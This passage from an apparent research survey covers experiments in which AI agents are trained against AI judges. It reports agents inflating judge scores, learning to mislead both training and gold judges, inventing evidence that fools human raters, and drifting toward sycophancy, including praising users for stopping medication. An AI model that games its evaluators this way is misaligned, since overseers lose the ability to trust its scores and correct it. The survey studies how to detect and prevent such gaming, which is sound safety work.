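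Zhou also ran a control that based the reward on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed, so the inflation came from optimizing against the judge. But when a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was both agent and judge, three of five seeds showed clear inflation and two showed none.

The judge failed even though it could solve 93% of the problems itself. When told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only exact matches accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the agent, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, here 7%. This method requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, committing to an answer first reduced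 the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

Questions with checkable answers can detect lost ability, invented facts and misplaced confidence, but they can't settle whether someone should take the $50. An agent that always calculates the toss's expected value correctly could still drift toward gambling or toward caution. Checkable questions are still worth including in the test set, because if the judge starts to accept more wrong answers to them, there is reason to trust its marks on the other questions less.

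### A gold evaluator

For questions without a checkable answer, experiments usually substitute a second model for ground truth. The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far one can optimize against a learned reward before the results get worse. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of those labels, and optimized against the proxies while recording the gold model's score.

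They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized agent and the starting one. In *best-of-n* sampling, the agent isn't trained at all, and the proxy simply picks the best of $n$ answers. The gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and under reinforcement learning it follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

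Both scores start at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, and both vary by method. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the curve can be calculated directly from $n$. The table uses made-up coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and assumes that the proxy score rises linearly with $d$, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw at larger distances.

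| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.77 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 3.00 |

The gold score climbs steeply at first, flattens out, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ (here 1.67, or about 43 answers) and then loses most of what it gained, while the proxy score keeps rising. The gap between them is already growing while the gold score is still improving, so only a fall in the gold score shows that the agent is getting worse.

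Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, so its values above 1,000 were predictions. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. They warn against using $d$ to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger $d$ for the same gain.

They also worked out what should happen if developers retrain the proxy on fresh labels along the way. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, then Gao and colleagues get

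$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Retraining a judge can therefore help, but the benefit comes from the fresh gold labels. Those labels are now part of the loop, so the experimenter needs a separate set to test the result.

Adding labels raises the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence the agent may use. Optimizing beyond a $K$ of about $\log M$ brings no more gain and risks a loss. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times as many labels would increase the best achievable gain by only about 25%.

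In these studies the gold model is correct by definition, but in an agent–judge experiment it stands in for people and can be wrong about what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models tend to share errors and that their method gives only a lower bound on the damage.

### When two judges diverge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) partly address the problem of an imperfect gold evaluator by tracking how two judges' scores change over time, ignoring the size of the gap between them. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the models' answers to separate test questions.

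On the medical questions, both scores for the largest agent rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern. A judge that is always five points too generous shifts its whole curve up by five points, which can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but the biases that matter in these loops usually depend on a feature of the answer. A judge that always gives 30 extra points for headings has fixed preferences, yet its average error grows as the agent uses more headings.

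Suppose both judges otherwise measure quality accurately. The training judge adds $b$ points for headings, the gold judge adds $g$ points, and a share $f_t$ of the agent's answers has headings in round $t$. Real quality cancels out, and

$$\text{gap}_t = (b - g)\,f_t.$$

In the illustration below, $b$ is 30, the share of answers with headings rises from 10% to 90%, and real quality falls from 50 to 44.

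| Gold judge's bonus for headings | Training judge's average | Gold judge's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 → 71 | 50 → 44 | 3 → 27 |
| 10 | 53 → 71 | 51 → 53 | 2 → 18 |
| 30 | 53 → 71 | 53 → 71 | 0 → 0 |

If the gold judge has a third of the training judge's bias, its score rises slightly while quality falls, and the only warning is the growing gap between the two judges' scores. If it has the same bias, the gap doesn't grow, so there is no warning.

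A false alarm is also possible. Suppose real quality rises from 50 to 55, the training judge ignores headings, and the gold judge deducts 10 points for them. The training judge's average then rises from 50 to 55, while the gold judge's falls from 49 to 46. The agent looks like it is exploiting its judge, although it has improved.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test fails if a judge's bias changes with the agent's answers. They also examined the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This is better evidence of exploitation than the curves alone. Their remedy, dropping a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, raised the largest agent's late gold score on science from 50 to 57, though nearly every result comes from a single run. Divergence between two judges' scores is a good reason to investigate, but the scores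 may also rise together because the judges share a weakness.

### When the agent fools both judges

Models often share weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Taking the gold evaluator from another company may not help, though, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much correlation between model judges from different providers as between those from the same one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

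Adding judges helps only a little. Zhou gave the trained agent's wrong answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. In one run, the panel still accepted 581 of the wrong answers (55%), compared with about 497 expected if the judges' errors were independent. So most of the failure came from each judge being easy to fool on its own, and the overlap in their errors made it somewhat worse. Training the agent against the whole panel didn't help. A larger judge that played no part in the training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

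Zhou also proves a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept more plausible-looking answers, and an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, then no voting rule can reject wrong answers that look plausible enough to convince every judge. A better gold evaluator has to use information that the training judge lacks, such as a reference answer, the source documents, the result of running the code, or a solution it has already committed to.

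The most worrying case is one in which the gold score looks excellent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, trained smaller judges on its marks, and then trained agents against those judges. When the smaller judges gave a mark immediately, the agents' training scores rose while their gold scores fell, as usual. When the judges reasoned before marking, the agents eventually scored very highly with the gold judge as well.

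This would pass the two-judge test, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the agent had learned to mislead judges instead of answering well. One agent did so in every output they inspected, more than 100 in total. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter the pattern didn't stop it. The same agent, with only 8 billion parameters, also scored about 90% in the creative writing part of a public benchmark that uses a different judge and marking format.

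Part of the explanation may be that Liu and colleagues had trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they left out this step, the gold score fell as usual, even though one such judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well on ordinary answers (85.1 against 85.9 out of 100 on an agreement scale). The imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so an agent that learned to exploit one judge could exploit both. This can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark's judge had no role in the training.

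An experimenter should therefore keep the gold evaluator's marks and reasoning out of the training judge's data, and test agreement on answers from late rounds as well as ordinary ones. Someone also has to read a random sample of the outputs, especially when every score is rising.

### Whether people do better

Human raters can be fooled too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained agents to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to check the results. Raters had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the agents' outputs, although the agents' accuracy had hardly changed. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted.

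| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the story questions and spent slightly longer on the trained agent's programs than on the original agent's. Some of the trained agent's arguments contained invented evidence that raters found convincing, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

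Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that around 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. Under these conditions, an agent can learn to sound right but can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation disappeared. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. In a reply published with the critique, the original team defended the limited information as realistic, since people with little time can't check long documents either.

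The critique is convincing about ordinary training, but the human results still show that an agent trained against a judge that can't check its answers may produce errors that people also miss. In Zhou's experiment, which had similar conditions, the agent was usually wrong and the judge had no reference. Agent–judge experiments often use such a judge, so researchers can't treat quick human ratings as ground truth without testing the raters.

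### A protocol for human ratings

The loop should never have trained on the test prompts, and the experimenter should never have used them to choose a judge or a stopping point. For each prompt, the experimenter samples fresh answers from the starting model, a middle round, the last round and the neutral-judge run. Ratings of early answers are a poor guide to late ones, because the agent may have learned habits that the early answers don't contain. The sample should also be random, because ratings of only the answers that the judge kept would reflect the judge's selection rather than the agent.

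Raters then mark the answers in mixed order, without knowing which round or condition each came from. Wen and colleagues also made sure no rater saw the same question twice, since a second look makes errors easier to find. Hiding the labels may not be enough if late answers have a recognisable style. Experimenters can check this by asking raters at the end to guess which answers came from late rounds. If they do much better than chance, their expectations may have influenced their marks.

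Quality and the value under study need separate questions, such as "Is this good advice?" and "Does this answer push the reader toward risk?" The two can have different answers, which a single overall mark would combine. In Hahm and colleagues' survey, for example, people chose answers with the planted keyword because those answers were better in other ways.

At least two people should rate each answer, so that the experimenter can measure how far they agree beyond chance. With $p_o$ for the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ for the rate expected by chance, the usual measure is

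$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If two raters each call 30% of answers too risky and agree on 80% of them, chance alone would give 58% agreement, so $\kappa$ is 0.52. Even skilled raters can differ a lot. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between raters was 0.63. The experimenter should calculate agreement separately for each round, because a fall suggests the answers have become harder to judge. High agreement doesn't prove the raters are right, since the same argument may have persuaded them all.

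To test for persuasion, the experimenter can include questions with known answers and record the share of wrong answers that raters accept in each round. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) instead uses *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This suits a study in which accuracy stays fixed, but in a loop, false trust also rises when the agent gets worse. Suppose raters always accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the agent's accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, false trust rises from 20% to 47%, although the raters are no easier to fool. The share of wrong answers accepted stays at 30%, so it is the better measure of persuasion. Wen and colleagues went further and compared only questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training.

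Gambling has no correct answer, so it needs a different test. Raters can choose between the $50 and the toss, read the agent's answer, and then choose again. Suppose reading an answer in favour of the toss moves 5% of raters toward gambling when the answer comes from the starting model, and 20% when it comes from the last round. The last-round answers are more persuasive, but they may also contain better arguments. To check, a second group of raters could see each answer alongside the best case against it and have as much time as they want. If most of the 20% shift remains, the arguments are probably sound. If it disappears, the agent has probably learned to persuade people in ways that stop working when they examine the answer carefully. The false-trust study supports this method, since participants who saw reasons both for and against an answer had the lowest rate of false trust.

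Collecting human ratings for every answer takes too long, but ratings of some answers can correct a gold evaluator that marks all of them. In each round, the experimenter averages the gold evaluator's marks over all the test answers, then adds the average human mark minus the average gold mark on the answers that people rated. Suppose the gold evaluator approves 72% of all answers in a late round. If it approves 73% of the rated answers and people approve 58% of them, the corrected estimate is 57%. The correction has to come from the same round, because a gold evaluator that matched people well at the start may overestimate human approval by 15 points by the end. If the experimenter uses these ratings to change the judge or decide when to stop, the ratings influence the loop, and the final test needs prompts and ratings that played no part in those decisions.

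## Running the loop for many rounds

Many of the loops described so far stopped after two to five rounds. That is long enough to see a value shift, but too short to show whether the shift would continue, level off or reverse in a system that keeps improving itself.

### What accumulates

The outcome depends partly on what each round passes to the next. If the agent's weights carry over, each update adds to the last. If every round restarts from the original model, a trait survives only if each new model relearns it from the training text. A co-trained judge also carries over its own changes. In other loops, the weights stay fixed while instructions or memory change, as in Stroganov's 101-version prompt experiment.

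*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's behavior can change through memory alone. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. Each version then worked through easy problems, where skipping the tool saved money, and kept a record of its choices and rewards in its prompt. As this record grew over five rounds, the GRPO-trained version's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%. Han and colleagues place the sharpest fall between rounds two and three, but in their table it comes earlier for all three versions.

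Accuracy on the hard problems was less regular. For the DPO-trained version, it fell from 62% to 53% and then 43% in the first two rounds, then went to 52%, 45% and 49% over the next three. A study that stopped after round two would have reported a 19-point loss and perhaps predicted a collapse, but one more round would have reduced the reported loss to 10 points.

### Why three rounds are too few

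The illustration below shows three ways the gambling rate could develop from 33%, in percent.

| Round | Steady rise | Levels off | Falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| 2 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 10 | 63 | 44 | 33 |

With 200 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the three columns can't be told apart in the first three rounds. To recognise the levelling off by round three, the experimenter would have to detect that the third step was about 3 points smaller than the first, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. Reducing the error to half the size of the difference would take roughly 4,500 prompts per round, and the variation between training runs would remain. By round ten, the steady rise is 19 points above the curve that levels off, and 200 prompts are more than enough to distinguish them.

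Counting rounds can also mislead, because rounds vary so much in size. In Zhou's self-judging loop, one round had 512 answers, four to each of 128 questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also scored 512 answers at a time, but they called this a step and ran many hundreds of them. Experimenters should therefore report the number of rounds, answers judged and weight updates, as well as the KL divergence from the starting model.

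### Twenty cycles without a judge

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether traits grow over many cycles. They planted seven traits:

- bliss (a mystical, effusive tone)
- misalignment (in practice, reckless financial advice)
- hopelessness
- luck (superstitious optimism)
- sycophancy
- pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares
- misanthropy

The experiments trained models using SFT on chat answers, SFT on free-form documents, and DPO. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the longest runs, on the bliss trait, lasted 20 cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts per trait, rating both the trait and coherence from 1 to 100.

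With $s(M_j)$ for the trait score after cycle $j$, a run counted as amplification if

$$\max_{j \geq 4}\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \geq 15,$$

where $M_{\text{seed}}$ is the model just after planting. Starting at cycle 4 excludes brief early jumps. But the rule accepts a single high score in any later cycle, even if the trait then disappears, so longer runs have more chances to pass by luck. Suppose noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 6 points and the cycles are independent. A six-cycle run would then pass by chance about 2% of the time, and a 20-cycle run about 10%.

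In the two SFT settings, each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, and traits mostly held steady or faded. The document runs amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. The exceptions depended on small details. In one chat setting, the luck trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 its score was near zero by cycle 6. Larger datasets made traits more stable without making them grow. With enough data, bliss lasted all 20 cycles at about its original strength.

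The breeder's equation predicts much the same result, because these models trained on their own unfiltered answers and the selection term was therefore zero. The SFT results show that repeated copying without selection rarely amplifies a trait. This makes them a good baseline for an agent–judge loop, but they don't show that a loop with a judge would be stable.

The DPO experiments did include a preference for the latest model's answers over the initial model's. When weights carried over between cycles, the luck and bliss scores rose reliably across many settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. With restarts, amplification occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, and even then the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

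A simple calculation shows why restarting matters so much. In the ideal case, a DPO round with a fixed judge multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward implied by the judge's preferences. If each round takes the last agent as its reference, then after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If each round starts from the previous round's policy, ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the $\beta$, so the agent is held much less tightly to its starting point than you would expect from the value of $\beta$. If each round restarts from $\pi_0$, the exponent stays at $r/\beta$. Suppose one round raises gambling from 33% to 43%, which multiplies the odds by 1.53. The rate reaches 64% after three rounds and 97% after ten with carry-over, but stays at 43% with restarts.

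Carrying weights over between rounds was not enough by itself to amplify traits. Roe and colleagues also tried it with document training on a 4-billion-parameter model and saw no significant amplification. In the SFT runs on hopelessness, carrying the weights over made little difference. Traits grew reliably only when weights carried over and a preference kept pushing in the same direction, and most agent–judge loops meet both conditions.

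### When the trait grows but the text falls apart

Some of the amplified models had stopped writing sensible answers. One SFT model reached nearly the maximum luck score with answers made up almost entirely of lucky emojis. Models with the hopelessness trait repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. These cases shouldn't count as value drift under the definition, because loss of ability explains much of the score. Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a partial safeguard, since an incoherent model is easy to notice.

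The safeguard is weakest under DPO with carry-over, where coherence scores mostly stayed fairly high while the traits grew, although in one example the average sentence length had fallen sharply by cycle 4. Some sycophantic SFT models also remained fluent on the surface while praising users for stopping their medication. A long run needs both a coherence score and a simple measure such as sentence length in every round, because a grading model may miss early signs of degradation.

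### What happened with new random seeds

Roe and colleagues then reran SFT settings in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs (25%) when they kept the same seed model and changed only the later randomness, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the seed model.

Some decline was likely because these settings were chosen for their unusual results. The second figure, 1 in 170, also has a more specific cause. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 training examples raised the seed model's trait score from about 5% to 40%, and two more examples took it past 80%. Because the score rose so steeply, a retrained seed model often never acquired the trait, which left the loop nothing to amplify. The figure therefore reflects both how unreliable the planting was and how fragile the growth was. An experimenter can separate the two by setting a range for the trait score in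 advance and starting the loop only from seed models that fall within it.

### Loops that break down late

Stability over a few rounds is weak evidence about later ones, because several loops looked stable until well into training. Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without using correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and was rewarded for those that reached the most common final answer. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, test accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. Accuracy peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed.

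When the model collapsed, its self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. It now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The loop rewards agreement, so 32 identical answers satisfy it perfectly. With 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over the data. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes. The same method can look safe or unsafe depending on the difficulty of the problems and the length of the run.

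Other loops weaken more gradually. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of the self-rewarding method on Llama 3.1 8B. As the model improved, its worst answers improved too. By the fourth round, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for chosen and rejected answers had shrunk to a ninth of its original size.

DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, Wang and colleagues prove that

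$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \leq C\,\|h_w - h_l\|,$$

where $C$ depends on the pair. The left side is the part of the update that gives it a direction, so it vanishes as the answers become alike. The benchmark results fit a loop that is running out of signal. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds, while scores on two other benchmarks peaked in the third round. Those final declines were small, however, and the one on Arena-Hard was well within its margin of error.

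A value score that levels off doesn't prove that the agent has settled on a value, because the training signal may have faded. To find out, the experimenter can train the final agent on new pairs that differ clearly in the value and see whether the score starts to move again.

Wang and colleagues' main remedy is to take rejected answers from the initial model when those score lower. With this change alone, the AlpacaEval win rate reached 29.1% after four rounds. But this method is close to the DPO set-up in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow most reliably, which also carried weights over and took rejected answers from the initial model. A fix that keeps quality improving may therefore also keep a value drifting. Wang and colleagues didn't measure values, so this remains to be tested.

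The table shows when the behaviour of several loops changed.

| Study | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Accuracy peaked, then collapsed | About step 400–600 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chosen and rejected answers became similar in quality | Over four rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | Gold score began to rise much faster | About step 700–1,000 |

The last row covers the agents that learned to mislead both their training judge and the gold judge. An experiment that stopped at step 500 would have shown slow progress and might have missed this most worrying result.

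*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a controller that rebalances the reward when a single component starts to dominate. The two versions performed nearly identically for the first full pass over the data. Without the controller, performance began to fall in the second pass with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and in the third with an 8-billion-parameter one. A one-pass comparison would not have shown the controller's effect.

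Agreement can also change late. In one setting of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a correlation-like measure of how much the judge's scores favoured a trait was negative early on but had reached +0.28 by step 79 of 80. Effects also do not always build up over rounds. A second round of subliminal transfer strengthened the effect under SFT but weakened it under DPO.

### What a frozen judge can reveal

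A frozen judge is the better choice for learning how an agent responds to constant pressure. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a convenient one, a frozen copy of the agent from before training. This judge starts with the agent's preferences but doesn't change as the agent trains.

A frozen judge is also useful for measurement in loops where the agent judges itself. In Zhou's experiment, the acceptance rate could have risen because the answers had become more convincing or because the judge had become more lenient. Zhou therefore had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The inflation lasted in an extension to five rounds, with acceptance near 90% and no clear change in accuracy.

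Fixing the training labels goes further than freezing the judge, because a frozen judge still marks every new answer and an agent can learn to exploit it. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on all the answers before training and kept those labels throughout, so the agent could no longer earn more reward by changing the vote. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the original method's.

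The main limitation of a frozen judge is that it can't show how the standard might drift. It may also end the experiment early, because the marks stop differing once every answer satisfies the judge.

### How a judge can confirm its own mistakes

If the judge changes with the agent, an error can reinforce itself. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Tan, Yuan and colleagues measured how this happens when a model rewards its own answers to mathematics problems.

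Suppose 10 of 16 answers to a problem agree on the same wrong number, four are correct, and two give other wrong numbers. A majority vote rewards the 10 wrong answers and withholds the reward from the four correct ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Training then makes the most popular answer more common, whether or not it is correct. If 14 answers come to share the wrong number and only one is correct, 15 of the 16 rewards are wrong. When the majority is right, every reward is right.

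Tan and colleagues track the size of the reward errors, whether they mostly favour wrong answers, and how closely the reward follows the agent's own opinion. For the last of these, with $r_i$ for the reward that answer $i$ receives and $\tilde r_i$ for the reward it would receive from the agent alone, they define

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|,$$

where $G$ is the number of answers. A value of 1 means that the loop contains no outside opinion at all.

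They also varied the errors artificially in a smaller model. With the total amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. In the main experiment, the starting model averaged 25.7% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with correct answers raised this to 38.9%, and majority voting raised it to 33.0%. Training with rewards from the model acting as a judge lowered the average from 25.7% to 13.4%.

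The judge's rewards followed the agent's opinion less closely overall than majority voting did, but they could still follow it closely on wrong answers. An average over all answers can hide this, so experimenters should calculate the measure separately for answers known to be wrong. The proposed remedy, which reached 37.5%, trains two models on their pooled answers and rewards, which reduces each model's influence over its own reward.

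### Updating the judge with other information

Two 2026 experiments update the judge without using its own judgments as labels. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write difficult tasks and another to solve them. The judge then learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. The solver's answer ranks above the task writer's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. Performance improved through at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods declined after two.

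The answers in these pairs may still differ in values as well as quality. If the solver has started to favour gambling and the task writer hasn't, the judge can learn to prefer answers that favour gambling and then reward them in the next round. Answers assembled from subtasks may also be longer, and the judge may learn to favour length. Chu and colleagues measured performance rather than values, so their ten rounds don't show whether this happened.

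In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the evaluator writes new yes-or-no criteria for each set of answers. It earns a reward for criteria that some answers meet and others don't, which keeps the marks from becoming identical as the agent improves. If a share $\bar v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is proportional to $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, so "Recommends the coin toss" would earn as much as its opposite. To give the criteria a direction, the designers also reward the evaluator for ranking a separate set of answers in a known order. Updated evaluators gave better training signals than outdated ones, and a model trained this way now answers tens of millions of requests a day in WeChat's search service.

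That ranked set would be a natural place to plant a bias. The experimenter could reverse the order of a few answers about risk, leave everything else unchanged, and see how far the bias spreads through the evaluator and then the agent.

When the judge is trained alongside the agent, the experimenter should have the first and latest versions of the judge each score both early and late answers.

| | Answers from the start | Answers from round 10 |
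|---|---|---|
| Judge from the start | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Judge from round 10 | 7.3 | 8.5 |

The loop's recorded score rises by 2.0 marks, from 6.5 to 8.5. The original judge scores the new answers 0.6 higher than the old ones, which accounts for 0.6 of the rise. Another 0.8 arises because the new judge scores the old answers that much higher than the original judge did. The remaining 0.6 appears only when the new judge marks the new answers, which means that the judge has come to reward something the agent now does more often. This could be a real improvement that the original judge missed or a drift shared by the agent and the judge, and only ground truth can distinguish the two.

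### Designing a long run

The most informative comparison is between a loop that carries the agent's weights over to the next round and an otherwise identical loop that restarts from the original agent each round. If the value drifts only when weights carry over, the weight updates are accumulating across rounds. If it drifts in both arms, the training text or the judge is probably carrying the change from one round to the next. If the judge is co-trained, each arm also needs a version with a frozen judge, because a judge that keeps its changes could push even a restarted agent further each round.

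The experimenter should fix the length of the run in advance, for example at 20 rounds and a set number of judged answers. An experiment about drift needs to continue past the peak, since the collapse is part of what it is meant to detect. A developer has good reason to stop at the peak, and Shafayat and colleagues located it well using correct answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems. The main result should be a measure such as the average shift over the last three rounds, which is less sensitive to a lucky round than the maximum.

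A few random seeds can easily miss an effect that occurs only sometimes. If drift appears in one run out of four, as in the replications with the original seed model, three runs will all miss it 42% of the time, and ten runs about 6% of the time. The rate can also differ between models. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed inflation, while the other two showed neither inflation nor a rise in the acceptance of wrong answers. Averaging all five would have suggested a moderate effect that wasn't typical of the runs. Some repeats should also start by planting the trait again, so that the result doesn't depend on one seed model.

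Finally, the experimenter should save every version of the agent and the judge, along with the answers and marks from each round. If a value shifts in round 12, the experimenter can then rerun the loop from round 10 several times with new seeds. If the value shifts in nearly all of the reruns, the cause was probably already present by round 10, and the saved versions can help find it. If it shifts in only a few, chance in the later rounds played a large part. Saved versions also allow tests that nobody planned before the run, such as applying a new value score to every round.

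## Sweeping across agent and judge size

A long run at one size shows what happens only at that size. The systems people worry about are much larger, so an experimenter will want to repeat the loop with bigger models to see whether the drift grows or shrinks. The result is very hard to interpret if the experimenter scales up the agent and the judge together, which is the obvious approach.

Suppose an agent with 1 billion parameters (1B) trains against a 4B judge, which ends up accepting 30% of the agent's wrong answers. A 4B agent then trains against an 8B judge, which ends up accepting 45%. The rate may be higher because the larger agent is better at finding its judge's weaknesses. The larger judge may also have different weaknesses, for instance because it can follow longer and more misleading arguments. Or the cause may be the size ratio, since the 8B judge was only twice the size of its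 agent, while the 4B judge was four times as large.

A *crossed design* trains every agent against every judge, which adds the two missing combinations. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers the judge would accept if only one of the three explanations were true.

| Agent | Judge | Judge size ÷ agent size | Only the agent matters | Only the judge matters | Only the gap matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
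| 1B | 4B | 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4B | 8B | 2 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 1B | 8B | 8 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 4B | 4B | 1 | 45 | 30 | 60 |

The original two runs fit all three explanations equally well, and either of the new ones would tell them apart.

Even a full grid can't measure three independent effects, because choosing the agent and the judge also fixes the gap. If $a$ and $j$ are the sizes of the agent and the judge, counted in doublings, the simplest model of an outcome $y$ is

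$$y = c + b_a\,a + b_j\,j.$$

If only the judge matters, $b_a$ is zero. If only the gap matters, $b_a = -b_j$, so doubling the size of both models changes nothing. In the last column of the table, doubling the agent's size adds 15 points and doubling the judge's removes 15. The grid can test either claim, but it needs some pairings in which the agent is more capable than the judge, because a problem that appears only once the agent overtakes its judge would not follow a linear trend.

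### The capability-gap account

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the most explicit version of the idea that oversight depends on a gap. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and gave each model an Elo rating (the chess system) in each role. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

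$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

which is 9% if the Guard is 400 points behind.

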